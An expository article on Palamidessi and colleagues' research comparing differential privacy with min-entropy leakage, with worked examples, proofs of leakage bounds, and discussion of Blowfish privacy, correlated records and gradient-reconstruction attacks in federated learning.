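# Catuscia Palamidessi on differential privacy and information leakage

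## Two ways to measure what a noisy answer reveals

Catuscia Palamidessi is an Italian computer scientist and a director of research at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, where she leads a team working on privacy and security. Between 2010 and 2015, she and four colleagues, Mário Alvim, Miguel Andrés, Konstantinos Chatzikokolakis and Pierpaolo Degano, compared differential privacy, a measure of privacy from database research, with min-entropy leakage, a measure from research on secure software.

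Their question is how much an attacker can still learn from a database that deliberately adds noise to its answers. Hospitals and census offices want to publish facts about a group without exposing its members, and exact answers make that hard. Suppose ten employees earn 3,000 euros a month on average, an eleventh joins, and the average rises to 3,100. Anyone who sees both averages and both head counts can work out that the newcomer earns 11 × 3,100 − 10 × 3,000 = 4,100 euros. Random error in each answer blurs such inferences.

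### Two ideals that proved too strong

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a database should teach nobody anything about an individual that they could not have learned without it. Cynthia Dwork (2006), in *Differential Privacy*, proved that no useful database can meet this standard, because an attacker may have other information. In Dwork's example, the attacker knows that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. A database that reports average heights by nationality then lets the attacker work out Gross's height, even if Gross is not in it. Dwork therefore proposed a relative guarantee, under which bad disclosures can still happen, but each should be about as likely with a person's data in the database as without.

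Software security had its own ideal, non-interference, under which nothing an outsider observes about a program may depend on the program's secrets. Ordinary password checkers violate it. Alvim, Andrés and colleagues (2011) point out in *Quantitative Information Flow and Applications to Differential Privacy* that an attacker learns from a failed login that the password is something else. If the checker compares digits one at a time and stops at the first mismatch, its running time also reveals how many leading digits were right. Suppose a password has three binary digits and all eight possibilities are equally likely. An attacker's chance of guessing it correctly is 1/8 at the start, 1/4 after one login attempt, and 1/2 after one attempt if the attacker also times the checker. Both checkers violate non-interference, but the one that stops early leaks more. Researchers began to measure leakage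 instead of forbidding it, and they called the new field quantitative information flow.

Research on anonymity developed in the same way. David Chaum's early definition required that an observer's evidence leave each suspect's probability of guilt unchanged, which real protocols seldom achieve. In *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow*, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2010) compared these histories and argued that the underlying problem is the same in each: someone holds a secret, a system produces something observable that depends on it, and an attacker tries to infer the secret from what the system reveals.

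### Differential privacy

A mechanism is a randomized procedure K that takes a database x and reports a noisy answer z to a query. Two databases are adjacent if they differ in the presence or value of exactly one individual. The mechanism satisfies ε-differential privacy, for some ε ≥ 0, if for every pair of adjacent databases x and x′ and every set S of possible answers

Pr[K(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(x′) ∈ S].

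When there are finitely many possible answers, checking each one is enough, because the inequality for a set follows from adding up the inequalities for its members. Adjacency is symmetric, so the ratio of the two probabilities always lies between e^−ε and e^ε. At ε = 0 every database produces the same distribution of answers, so privacy is complete but the answers are useless.

The running example is a survey that asks one person a yes/no question. The person gives the true answer with probability 3/4 and the false one with probability 1/4.

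| True answer | Reports "yes" | Reports "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| No | 1/4 | 3/4 |

The database here is a single entry with two possible values, which gives two adjacent databases. Each report is three times as likely under one true value as under the other, so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, about 1.10.

The meaning of "adjacent" changed between the papers, which matters when comparing their formulas. In 2010 Alvim and colleagues counted two databases as adjacent only if one contained a single extra record. Changing a person's value therefore took two steps, deleting the old record and inserting a new one, which weakened the guarantee for such a change to e^(2ε). From 2011 on, they treated absence as one of the values a person could have. Every database became a list of u entries, one per person, each with v possible values, giving v^u possible databases. Any change to one entry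 then counted as a single step.

### Min-entropy leakage

Information theorists call the table above a channel. It has one row for each input and one column for each output, and each cell gives the probability of that output given that input. Any mechanism with finitely many inputs and outputs has such a table, and this connects differential privacy to quantitative information flow, where the input is the secret and the output is what the attacker sees.

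The attacker starts with a prior, a probability π(x) for each possible secret x, which also carries whatever side information he has. If he must guess at once, he names the likeliest secret and succeeds with probability

V(X) = max over x of π(x),

the prior vulnerability. If he sees the output z first, he names the x that makes π(x) · p(z|x) largest. Adding up his chances over all outputs gives the posterior vulnerability

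V(X|Z) = Σ over z of max over x of π(x) · p(z|x).

Min-entropy leakage, measured in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of V(X|Z) / V(X). Min-entropy is the negative logarithm of vulnerability, so the leakage is the min-entropy before the observation minus the min-entropy after it.

In the survey, suppose the attacker initially gives "yes" and "no" probability 1/2 each, so the prior vulnerability is 1/2. After hearing the report, he believes it. Each of the two possible reports contributes 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 to the posterior vulnerability, which is therefore 3/4. The leakage is log2(1.5), about 0.585 bits.

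The leakage depends on the attacker's prior. An attacker who thought "yes" 60% likely still guesses correctly with probability 3/4, so the leakage falls to log2(1.25), about 0.32 bits. One who thought "yes" 90% likely will guess "yes" whatever he hears, because even after a reported "no", "yes" is three times as probable as "no". His probability of success stays at 0.9, so the leakage is zero. The value of ε is ln 3 in every case, because the definition of differential privacy doesn't involve a prior.

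To remove the dependence on the prior, one can take the largest leakage over all priors, the min-capacity. Braun, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2009), in *Quantitative Notions of Leakage for One-try Attacks*, showed in a few lines that a uniform prior always attains it. In each column the largest value of π(x) · p(z|x) cannot exceed the largest π(x) times the largest p(z|x). Summing over the columns and dividing by the largest π(x), which is the prior vulnerability, leaves at most the sum of the column maxima. Under a uniform prior the inequality becomes an equality. Hence

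min-capacity = log2 of Σ over z of max over x of p(z|x).

For the survey the column maxima are 3/4 and 3/4, their sum is 3/2, and the min-capacity is again 0.585 bits.

The papers of 2010 and 2011 give this formula without the logarithm. Braun and colleagues had defined leakage as the plain ratio of the two vulnerabilities, for which the sum of the column maxima is correct. The later papers probably kept that expression when they switched to a definition in bits. The survey shows the error, because a yes/no secret cannot contain 1.5 bits. Alvim, Andrés and colleagues (2015) restored the logarithm in *On the information leakage of differentially-private mechanisms*. The sum without the logarithm is called Bayes' capacity.

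### Where the two measures differ

The two measures agree when ε = 0, because all rows of the channel are then identical, so the output carries no information about the input and the leakage is zero. They differ in that leakage is an average over all the answers a mechanism might give, weighted by probability, while differential privacy constrains every answer, however rare. In the 2015 article, Alvim and colleagues suggest that the worst case suits an individual, for whom a single breach may be dramatic, and that the average suits a company, which can spread the cost of incidents. They decline to call either measure better in general.

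The measures also behave differently when queries accumulate. Two mechanisms with parameters ε₁ and ε₂ together satisfy (ε₁ + ε₂)-differential privacy, so a curator can limit the total privacy loss for a series of queries in advance. Quantitative information flow has no equally simple rule. If the person in the survey answers the same question twice, with fresh noise each time, the privacy parameter doubles to 2 ln 3. But the attacker's chance of guessing correctly, starting from a uniform prior, stays at 3/4, because the confidence he gains when the two reports match is offset by the cases where they conflict and leave him at even odds. A third answer breaks the ties and raises his chance to 27/32, about 84%. Min-entropy leakage increases only when new evidence makes a single best guess more likely to be right.

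### Why one guess

Most earlier work on information flow used Shannon entropy, the sum of −p · log2(p) over the probabilities p of the possible secrets. It corresponds to an attacker who may ask any number of questions of the form "does the secret belong to this set?" and wants to ask as few as possible. In the 2011 tutorial, Alvim and colleagues give the example of a secret with eight possible values, two of probability 1/4, two of 1/8 and four of 1/16. The best strategy halves the remaining probability with each question and takes 2.75 questions on average, which equals the Shannon entropy in bits. An attacker with a single try guesses one of the two most likely values and succeeds a quarter of the time, so the min-entropy is 2 bits.

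The gap between the two measures can be enormous. Geoffrey Smith, whose 2009 paper gave the field its definition of vulnerability, observed that the Shannon entropy of a secret can be arbitrarily high even if the secret is easy to guess. He compared programs like these. Both hold a 64-bit secret, with every value equally likely. Program A outputs the secret if it is divisible by 8 and otherwise outputs the number 1. Program B always outputs the last nine bits. Afterwards, about 55.8 bits of Shannon entropy remain on average for A and 55 for B, so A is slightly safer by Shannon's measure. But A reveals the entire secret one time in eight, whereas B leaves an attacker one chance in 2^55 of guessing it. Min-entropy leakage is about 61 bits for A and 9 for B, which correctly ranks A as less safe if the concern is a correct guess.

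Neither program involves randomness, but Braun and colleagues found the same mismatch in noisy systems. They give two channels with three inputs each. Under a uniform prior, both channels double an attacker's chance of success from 1/3 to 2/3. Yet the Shannon capacity, the largest Shannon leakage over all priors, is 1/3 of a bit for one channel and 2/3 of a bit for the other.

Alfréd Rényi introduced min-entropy as one member of a family of entropies, but he never defined the min-entropy that remains after an observation. One candidate definition averages the min-entropies remaining after each possible output. Smith's version, which Palamidessi's group adopted, averages the attacker's chances of success and then takes the logarithm. Alvim and colleagues prefer it partly because it never makes leakage negative. For the attacker who starts 90% sure of "yes", the survey shows that the other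 definition gives a leakage of about −0.009 bits. This would suggest that hearing an answer made the secret slightly safer, although his chance of success has not changed.

Assuming a single guess is still a modelling choice. It suits a database, where an attacker usually can't find out whether his guess was right. It fits less well when he can keep guessing, as with a stolen password file.

### The papers

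In an unpublished report of December 2010, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis, Degano and Palamidessi thank the computer scientist Daniel Le Métayer for drawing their attention to differential privacy and its possible link with information flow. They treated the step from the true answer to the reported one as a channel and proved that differential privacy limits its leakage, under both Shannon's measure and min-entropy. They also found that low leakage does not guarantee differential privacy.

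Andrés joined the other four authors for the first of two conference papers in 2011. In *Differential Privacy: on the trade-off between Utility and Information Leakage*, Alvim, Andrés and colleagues (2011) stopped using Shannon entropy and considered the whole database instead of a single answer. They proved a limit on leakage that some mechanisms reach. They also studied utility, or how well an honest user can recover the true answer from the noisy one, and built mechanisms that maximize it in certain symmetric cases.

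In the second conference paper, *On the relation between Differential Privacy and Quantitative Information Flow*, Alvim, Andrés and colleagues (2011), without Degano, explained where the earlier results came from. Drawing each database as a point and joining adjacent ones with lines gives a highly symmetric network, and this symmetry makes the leakage calculable. This let them extend the results on utility to more kinds of query and tighten the limit on leakage about one person. The same four wrote the tutorial later that year as lecture notes for a school on security. It contains little new mathematics, but it explains the two kinds of attacker more fully than the research papers.

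All five also wrote the definitive version, a 2015 article in the *Journal of Computer Security*. It gives full proofs, replaces a specially devised symmetry condition with a standard one from graph theory, and distinguishes more carefully between results that hold for every prior and results that require a uniform prior.

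## How differential privacy limits leakage about a whole database

If a mechanism satisfies ε-differential privacy, its min-entropy leakage about a database of u people with v possible values each is at most

u · log2( v·e^ε / (v − 1 + e^ε) ) bits,

whatever the attacker's prior. Alvim and colleagues prove this in the 2015 article, and they show that for every u, v and ε some mechanism leaks exactly this much. At ε = 0 the formula gives zero. As ε grows it approaches u · log2 v, which is all the information in the database if every possible database is equally likely.

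Braun and colleagues showed that leakage is largest under a uniform prior, so a bound for that case covers all the others. The theorem limits how much the answer multiplies the attacker's chance of guessing the database, not the chance itself. If the bound is 1 bit, an attacker who starts with a 40% chance might still reach 80%.

### A rough bound

Under a uniform prior, the leakage is the logarithm of the sum of the column maxima, so limiting the leakage requires an upper bound on this sum. Differential privacy directly constrains only adjacent databases, but its bounds can be chained. If two databases differ in d people's entries, changing one person's entry at a time turns the first into the second. Each change alters the probability of a given answer by a factor of at most e^ε, so d changes alter it by a factor of at most e^(εd).

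Because no two databases differ in more than u entries, the maximum in each column of the channel table is at most e^(εu) times any other entry in that column. The entries of each row add up to 1, so the column maxima add up to at most e^(εu). The leakage is therefore at most u · ε · log2(e), or about 1.44 · u · ε bits.

This argument gives a loose bound because it treats every column as if its maximum were as far as possible from the chosen row. A tighter bound must account for how many databases lie at each distance.

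### The proof

The databases form a Hamming graph, in which lines join adjacent databases. The distance between two databases is the number of lines on the shortest path between them, which equals the number of people whose entries differ. If v = 2, the graph is a u-dimensional cube.

Alvim and colleagues first rearrange the channel table so that the largest entry of every column lies on the diagonal. A column's largest entry is in the row of the database that an attacker with a uniform prior would guess after seeing that column's output. If several outputs lead to the same guess, they add the columns together and label the sum with the guessed database. If no output leads to a particular database, they give it a column of zeros. The new table has one row and one column per database. Its column maxima have the same sum as before, because the merged columns all had their maxima in the same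 row. It still satisfies ε-differential privacy, since inequalities of the form p ≤ e^ε · q still hold when added together.

The diagonal entries may still differ, because a mechanism can make some databases easier to guess than others. The next step uses symmetry to replace them all with their average. Some relabellings of the databases keep adjacent databases adjacent, such as swapping two people's entries in every database or exchanging two values in one person's entry. Combinations of these can map any database to any other, so the graph is vertex-transitive.

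Applying such a relabelling to the rows and columns of the table together shuffles the diagonal entries among themselves and preserves the privacy guarantee. We can do this for every relabelling that keeps adjacent databases adjacent, then average the resulting tables. Each database takes every position equally often, so every diagonal entry of the averaged table equals the mean of the original ones. Their sum is unchanged, and so is the leakage under a uniform prior.

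Another kind of symmetry, distance-regularity, also works. In a distance-regular graph, if two points are at distance d, the number of neighbours of the second that lie one step closer to the first depends only on d, and so does the number that lie one step farther away. For databases, restoring any of the d differing entries brings them closer, which gives d neighbours. Changing any of the u − d matching entries to one of v − 1 other values moves them apart, which gives (u − d)(v − 1). One can then replace each entry of the table with the average of all entries whose row and column are equally far apart. Because the numbers of neighbours are fixed, the averages for distances d and d + 1 differ by a factor of at most e^ε, so the new table is still private.

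Neither distance-regularity nor vertex-transitivity implies the other. One of the 28-vertex Chang graphs is distance-regular but not vertex-transitive. The corners and edges of a truncated tetrahedron form a graph that is vertex-transitive but not distance-regular. The graph of databases has both symmetries, so the proof can use either average here. The choice matters when the authors reuse the proof for utility, because the graph of a query's answers may have only one of the symmetries.

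In the second conference paper of 2011, Alvim and colleagues required more than vertex-transitivity. They needed a set of exactly as many relabellings as the graph has points, which together carry each point to every position. In 2015 they averaged over all the relabellings, which made the extra condition unnecessary.

What remains is to add up a row. Let m be the common diagonal entry. It is the largest entry in the table and, under a uniform prior, the attacker's chance of guessing correctly. By the chaining argument, an entry whose row and column are at distance d is at least m / e^(εd). There are C(u,d) · (v − 1)^d databases at distance d from any given one, because there are C(u,d) ways to choose the d people who differ and v − 1 other values for each of them. Since the row adds up to 1,

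m · Σ over d from 0 to u of C(u,d) · (v − 1)^d / e^(εd) ≤ 1.

By the binomial theorem, the sum equals (1 + (v − 1)/e^ε)^u. Hence

m ≤ ( e^ε / (v − 1 + e^ε) )^u.

Before seeing the answer, the attacker's chance was 1/v^u. Dividing m by this and taking the logarithm gives the theorem.

### A mechanism that reaches the bound

Alvim and colleagues illustrate the result with a database of two people, Alice and Bob. Each has blue eyes, has black eyes or is absent, so u = 2, v = 3 and there are nine possible databases. If ε = ln 2, then e^ε = 2 and the largest entry the proof allows is (2/4)² = 1/4. A mechanism attains this maximum if it outputs one of the nine databases and makes every inequality in the proof an equality. The probability of an output is then 1/4 if it matches the true database, and it halves with each person whose value differs.

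| People whose entries differ | Number of databases | Probability of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/4 |

The totals add up to 1, so this is a valid channel row. Changing one person's entry in the true database changes its distance from any output by at most one, so it changes the probability of that output by at most a factor of 2. The mechanism therefore satisfies (ln 2)-differential privacy. An attacker with a uniform prior has a 1/9 chance of guessing the database before seeing the output and a 1/4 chance afterward. The leakage is log2(9/4), about 1.17 bits, which matches the formula exactly and is below the rough bound of 2 bits.

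The same construction works for any u, v and ε, so no smaller bound in terms of these three numbers holds for all mechanisms. In the first 2011 paper, Alvim and colleagues gave the largest entry in the eye-colour table as 3e^ε/(2 + e^ε). This is incorrect, because at ε = ln 2 it equals 1.5, and a probability cannot exceed 1. The 2015 article gives the correct expression, e^(2ε)/(2 + e^ε)².

This mechanism is equivalent to asking Alice and Bob separately. Each reports the true value with probability 1/2 and each of the two false values with probability 1/4. Multiplying these probabilities gives 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, as in the table. In general, each person reports the truth with probability e^ε/(v − 1 + e^ε) and each false value with probability 1/(v − 1 + e^ε). The yes/no survey, where an answer is true with probability 3/4, is the case u = 1, v = 2 and ε = ln 3. So the mechanism that leaks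 most about the whole database publishes a copy of it with independent noise in every entry, which is why the bound is proportional to u.

### How much leakage the bound allows

Suppose a database holds one yes/no fact about each of 100 people, so u = 100 and v = 2. With a uniform prior, its min-entropy is 100 bits. The table gives the bound for three values of ε, along with the attacker's chances against the noisy copy whose leakage equals the bound.

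| ε | Bound on leakage | Chance of guessing one entry | Chance of guessing all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.0 bits | 52.5% | about 2^−93 |
| 1 | 54.8 bits | 73.1% | about 2^−45 |
| 5 | 99.0 bits | 99.3% | 51% |

At ε = 5 the bound is 99.03 bits, and an attacker may be able to guess the entire database more than half the time. Alvim and colleagues conclude that this combination of parameters is not safe. At ε = 0.1 the attacker's chance can still grow about 130-fold, but it remains negligible because it started at 2^−100. A leakage figure for a whole database therefore means little unless one also knows how hard the database was to guess beforehand.

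The middle row, ε = 1, is harder to judge because an attacker has practically no hope of guessing all 100 entries but gets almost three in four of them right. Under min-entropy leakage, an attack succeeds only if every entry is correct, so a guess with 99 correct entries counts as a failure.

### Mechanisms with few possible answers

A noisy copy of the database has v^u possible values, but most queries have far fewer possible answers. No column maximum can exceed 1, so a mechanism with r possible outputs leaks at most log2 r bits, regardless of ε. If someone asks how many of the 100 people have a disease, and the mechanism reports a whole number from 0 to 100, the leakage cannot exceed log2(101), about 6.7 bits.

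Alvim and colleagues combine the two constraints. For a mechanism with r possible outputs, they bound the leakage by

log2( r·e^(εu) / ((v − 1 + e^ε)^ℓ − e^(εℓ) + e^(εu)) ),

where ℓ is the largest whole number for which v^ℓ ≤ r. They only sketch part of the proof, which adapts the rearrangement and averaging to a smaller table. If r = v, the formula simplifies to log2( v·e^(εu) / (v − 1 + e^(εu)) ).

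The case of two values and two outputs is easy to check directly. Let p be the largest probability of "yes" on any database, and q the largest probability of "no". Where "yes" has probability p, "no" has probability 1 − p, which by chaining is at least q/e^(εu). Likewise, 1 − q is at least p/e^(εu). Adding the two inequalities gives

p + q ≤ 2·e^(εu) / (1 + e^(εu)).

The right-hand side is always less than 2, so the leakage stays below 1 bit however many people the database contains. For 100 people and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 0.9999 bits, compared with 7.0 bits from the general theorem.

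The general theorem is still tight, because the mechanism that reaches its bound needs v^u outputs. The bound for few outputs is not always tight, because the chaining argument uses only the two ends of the path between databases and leaves out the constraints from the databases in between. With two people, two values each and ε = ln 2, this bound limits p + q to 1.6, which corresponds to 0.68 bits. With the intermediate constraints included, the maximum is 1.5, or 0.58 bits.

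### Barthe and Köpf's parallel result

Gilles Barthe and Boris Köpf studied the same problem independently. Their 2011 paper, *Information-Theoretic Bounds for Differentially Private Mechanisms*, was the first to connect differential privacy with min-entropy leakage about the whole database. Barthe and Köpf focused on hiding whether a person takes part, so they gave each entry two possible values, present or absent.

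For such databases they obtained the rough bound u · ε · log2(e), according to *A Graph Symmetrisation Bound on Channel Information Leakage under Blowfish Privacy* (Edwards, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2021). They then improved it by using more of the structure of differential privacy, but noted that the result was still not tight in general. For 100 people and ε = 0.1, the rough bound is 14.4 bits, about twice the true maximum of 7.0. At ε = 5 it is 721 bits, although the database contains only 100 bits. The rough bound is more accurate when each person has many possible values, because the exact formula approaches u · ε · log2(e) as v grows.

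For every u and ε, Barthe and Köpf also constructed a channel that leaks u · log2( 2e^ε / (e^ε + 1) ) bits, which is the formula of Alvim and colleagues with v = 2. No valid bound can be lower than this. Since this leakage grows in proportion to u, no bound that ignores the size of the database can hold for all mechanisms.

Barthe and Köpf left the best possible bound as an open question, though they proved that an algorithm could settle it for bounds of a certain algebraic form. Alvim and colleagues answered it by proving that no mechanism can leak more than their formula gives. They report in a footnote that Barthe and Köpf, in discussion, said they had conjectured the same formula.

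### Databases without the symmetry

The proof depends on treating all changes to a person's entry alike. Blowfish privacy, a generalization of differential privacy, drops this assumption. Its users specify in a policy which pairs of values an attacker must find hard to tell apart, and which databases are possible given what is publicly known. A policy for salaries might protect the difference between 3,000 and 3,100 euros a month but not the difference between 3,000 and 30,000. An attacker may then learn roughly what someone earns, but the mechanism can add less noise for the same ε because it protects fewer distinctions.

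If public knowledge rules out no databases, two databases are adjacent under such a policy when they differ in one person's entry and the policy protects that pair of values. Databases can have different numbers of neighbours in the resulting graph. For example, if there are four possible salaries and the policy protects only pairs of consecutive salaries, the lowest salary has one neighbour and the second lowest has two. Edwards and colleagues prove that any graph can arise from some policy, so a general bound cannot rely on symmetry.

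They keep the first step of the earlier proof, which moves the column maxima to the diagonal. Then they group the databases into orbits, where two databases are in the same orbit if a relabelling that preserves adjacency maps one to the other. Averaging makes the diagonal entries equal within each orbit, but not between orbits. They conclude that if the graph is connected, the leakage is at most D · ε · log2(e) bits for every prior, where D is the graph's diameter, the largest distance between any two databases. The averaging is unnecessary here, because the argument for the rough bound, which used a single row of the table, gives the same result with D in place of u.

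A policy that protects fewer pairs makes the graph sparser and its diameter larger. With 20 people and the four salaries, the diameter D is 20 if the policy protects every pair of salaries and 60 if it protects only neighbouring ones. At ε = 0.1, this raises the bound from 2.9 to 8.7 bits. Edwards and colleagues note that this is expected, because min-entropy leakage measures all information about the database, whether or not the policy treats it as secret.

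Public knowledge can also split the graph into separate pieces with no path between them. Blowfish privacy then places no limit on how clearly the answer reveals which piece contains the database. For q pieces with diameters D₁ to D_q, the bound on leakage is log2( e^(εD₁) + … + e^(εD_q) ). Even at ε close to zero, this allows log2 q bits, enough to identify the piece.

Edwards and colleagues show that their bound is tight only in a limit. In their example, the graph has n pieces, each of diameter 1. As ε approaches zero, both the bound and the leakage approach log2 n, the number of bits needed to identify the piece. The example does not show how close the bound is to the leakage when the graph is connected.

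In some connected cases, their bound is far from the best available. One of their examples is a policy that protects only neighbouring values on a circle, such as times of day. With 24 hours, the diameter is 12 per person, so at ε = 0.1 their bound is 1.73 bits per person. Rotating the circle can move any hour to any other, so the graph is vertex-transitive and the original proof still applies. Counting the hours at each distance, as Alvim and colleagues did for databases, lowers the bound to 0.78 bits per person.

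## Leakage about one person, and why low leakage is not enough

People in a database usually care more about their own entry than about the whole database. To measure leakage about one entry, Alvim and colleagues assume in the first 2011 paper that the attacker already knows the other u − 1 entries. They fix those entries and keep only the v rows of the channel table that match them, one for each possible value of the remaining entry. The leakage about that person is the min-entropy leakage of this smaller table.

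Any two of the v remaining databases are adjacent, so the rough bound for a whole database applies with u = 1. The leakage is therefore at most ε · log2(e), or about 1.44 · ε bits.

The 2010 report gave a bound twice as large, 2ε · log2(e), because it counted a change to one person's value as two steps. Alvim and colleagues stated this bound for leakage about the true answer to a query, but their proof treats any two true answers as if they came from databases that differ in one person's entry. Without this assumption the bound fails. At ε = 0.1 it allows 0.29 bits, but a noisy count of 100 people can leak about 2.6 bits about the true count. The later papers describe the result as one about an individual, which the proof supports.

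The second 2011 paper and the 2015 article tighten the limit to

log2( v·e^ε / (v − 1 + e^ε) ) bits,

which is the formula for a whole database with u = 1. The yes/no survey attains the new bound.

In the 2015 article, Alvim and colleagues give the example of a disease database in which each person is affected, unaffected or absent, so v = 3. At ε = 1.35, the older bound is 1.95 bits and the new one is about 0.98. A secret with three possible values contains at most log2(3), or 1.58 bits, so the older bound ruled nothing out. The new one limits an attacker with a uniform prior to a 66% chance of guessing correctly. For small ε, the new bound is about (v − 1)/v times the old one, so it halves the limit for a yes/no fact but hardly changes it for a secret with 100 possible values.

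### Correlated records

Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala argued in 2011 that when records are correlated, limiting what an attacker learns when he already knows everyone else's data may not limit what attackers who know less can learn. Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues recount the pair's example in *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage*. Bob's data in a medical database match those of many other patients, so the other records amplify the effect of his value on the answer.

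Suppose ten people, including Bob, all have the same yes/no value. The attacker knows this and considers "yes" and "no" equally likely. The curator publishes the number of "yes" entries with Laplace noise, which for a count has an average size of 1/ε, or 10 at ε = 0.1. The true count is either 0 or 10, so the attacker guesses "yes" if the published number is above 5. He is wrong only if the noise pushes the count past 5, which has probability ½ · e^(−0.5), or about 0.30. He guesses Bob's value correctly with probability about 0.70, whereas the one-person bound would allow only 0.525. If 100 people shared the value, he would be right 99.7% of the time.

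The theorem still holds, because it concerns an attacker who knows the other nine values. That attacker already knows Bob's value too, so he learns nothing from the published count. The attacker who succeeds 70% of the time knew less beforehand, so he had more to learn. The leakage to him is 0.48 bits, which is above the one-person bound of 0.07 bits but below the bound of 0.70 bits for a database of ten. The ten-person bound applies to him because each row of the table for Bob's value alone is an average of rows in the full table, and averaging cannot raise a column's maximum.

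If the ten values were independent, the one-person bound would hold even for an attacker who knew none of the other nine. The probability of an answer given each of Bob's possible values would be an average over the same distribution of the other nine entries, so the ratio between any two of these averages could not exceed e^ε.

In the 2015 article, Alvim and colleagues accept that nobody can limit an attacker's chance of success without an assumption about the prior. They reply that a limit on leakage needs no such assumption, since prior knowledge makes a secret easier to guess both before and after the answer. In the example, an attacker with a uniform prior over the 1,024 possible databases has at most a 0.16% chance of guessing all ten entries after the answer. The attacker who knows about the correlation guesses them all 70% of the time, but he started at 50%. His improvement by a factor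 of 1.39 is within the limit of 1.63 that applies to every prior.

This defends the theorem but gives Bob little assurance, because the limit that applies to him grows with the size of the database. Another defence, a causal reading of differential privacy described by Saeidian and colleagues, counts an inference about Bob as a breach only if including his data caused it. In the example, a count of the other nine people would still let the attacker guess Bob's value correctly 68% of the time, so Bob's own record adds less than two percentage points. Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, argued similarly in a comment on Princeton CITP's blog post *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*. He denied that differential privacy assumes independent records and suggested that only other, stronger guarantees need that assumption.

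### Low leakage without differential privacy

Differential privacy limits leakage, but low leakage does not imply differential privacy. Suppose a mechanism prints a warning with probability one in a million on one database and never on an adjacent one, and otherwise prints the same neutral message. The column maxima are 0.000001 and 1, so the leakage is at most log2(1.000001), about 0.0000014 bits. Yet the mechanism is not ε-differentially private for any finite ε, because one in a million is more than any multiple of zero. Anyone who sees the warning knows which of the two databases produced it.

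Alvim and colleagues used an output of this kind in the first 2011 paper, explaining that improbable outputs have little effect on an average. This holds for a secret with few possible values, such as one person's entry, but not for every secret. For example, a mechanism might publish 100 yes/no entries in full once in a million runs and otherwise report nothing. With a uniform prior, its leakage is about 80 bits, because it raises the chance of guessing all the entries correctly from one in 2^100 to about one in a million.

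Leakage can also be low because of the prior. In an example in both the 2010 report and the 2015 article, every input except one produces the same distribution of outputs. If the attacker thinks the exceptional input is unlikely enough, he never guesses it, whatever output he sees, and the leakage is zero. But its output probabilities can still differ from those of the other inputs by an arbitrarily large factor, so ε can be arbitrarily large.

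This second example does not apply to min-capacity, which is the leakage under the worst prior, so the 2010 report adds a symmetric one with m inputs and m outputs. Each input produces the output with the same number with a small probability β, and each of the other outputs with probability (1 − β)/(m − 1). Seeing output 7 is therefore strong evidence that the secret is not 7. With m = 100 and β = 0.000001, an attacker with a uniform prior improves his chance of guessing the secret from 1/100 to about 1/99, so the min-capacity is only 0.0145 bits. But each output is about 10,100 times less likely for the input with the same number than for any other input, so ε is about 9.2, and it grows without limit as β approaches zero.

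For this reason, the authors considered a weaker definition of privacy in 2010. They found the nearly excluded input "quite harmless", although it alone makes ε unbounded. They suggested that limiting min-capacity might give enough privacy in some situations, since it limits how much better the attacker can get at guessing the secret.

Whether such an exclusion is harmless depends on what the attacker believed beforehand. Ruling out one of 100 equally likely values hardly matters. But suppose value 7 means "healthy", the others are diseases, and the attacker was 99% sure that the person was healthy. If the output excludes value 7, he learns that the person is ill and considers each disease 100 times as likely as before.

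By 2015 Palamidessi and her co-authors no longer proposed min-capacity as a replacement. They held instead that the choice between worst-case and average protection depends on context.

Unlike ε, leakage at a fixed prior also does not follow an additive rule when mechanisms are combined. In the yes/no survey, an attacker who starts 90% sure of "yes" learns nothing useful from a single report, but three independent reports of "no" would change his mind. Three mechanisms that each leak zero bits therefore leak 0.044 bits together.

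Min-capacity behaves better in that, when two mechanisms use independent noise, the min-capacity of their combination is at most the sum of their min-capacities. Each entry of the combined table is a product of two entries, one from each mechanism's table, and the maximum of a product is at most the product of the maxima. A curator could therefore set a budget in bits, though it would limit only the average over all possible answers.

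### Other goals than an exact guess

Min-entropy leakage measures only how much a system helps an attacker guess the secret exactly, but a real attacker might want only a close guess or one person's entry. In 2012 Alvim, Chatzikokolakis, Palamidessi and Geoffrey Smith proved that Bayes' capacity, the sum of the column maxima, bounds the leakage for these goals too. Their result became known as the Miracle Theorem.

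Let g(w, x) ≥ 0 be the attacker's gain from taking action w when the secret is x. An output z contributes

max over w of Σ over x of π(x) · p(z|x) · g(w, x)

to his expected gain. Replacing p(z|x) with the largest entry in its column can only increase this expression. That entry does not depend on x, so it moves outside the sum and leaves the best expected gain without any observation. Adding up over all outputs shows that the mechanism multiplies the attacker's expected gain by at most the Bayes' capacity, whatever his prior and whatever he wants.

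For the mechanism with the one-in-a-million warning, the factor is at most 1.000001. In other cases the guarantee can be very loose. At ε = 1, an attacker who sees a noisy copy of 100 yes/no entries and tries to guess as many as possible correctly improves from 50% to 73%, a factor of 1.46, while the mechanism's Bayes' capacity is 2^54.8.

In *Comparing privacy notions for protection against reconstruction attacks in machine learning*, Biswas, Dras and colleagues (2025), including Palamidessi, asked whether Bayes' capacity or ε better predicts how well an attacker can recover training data. They studied federated learning, in which participants train a shared model without pooling their data. Each participant computes a gradient, which shows how to adjust the model to reduce its errors on that participant's data, and sends it to a central server. Whoever runs the server can sometimes reconstruct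 the original images from a gradient, so participants may add noise to the gradient before sending it.

They compared two kinds of noise. Gaussian noise perturbs a gradient in every direction and satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which adds a small allowance δ to the right-hand side of the usual inequality. Von Mises–Fisher noise changes a gradient's direction but not its length, and satisfies metric privacy, under which the permitted ratio of probabilities grows with the distance between two inputs, here the angle between gradients. Because ε means different things in the two definitions, they converted both guarantees to (ε, δ)-differential privacy, with δ = 1/60,000. They also derived Bayes' capacity for continuous outputs by replacing the sum of column maxima with an integral of the highest probability densities.

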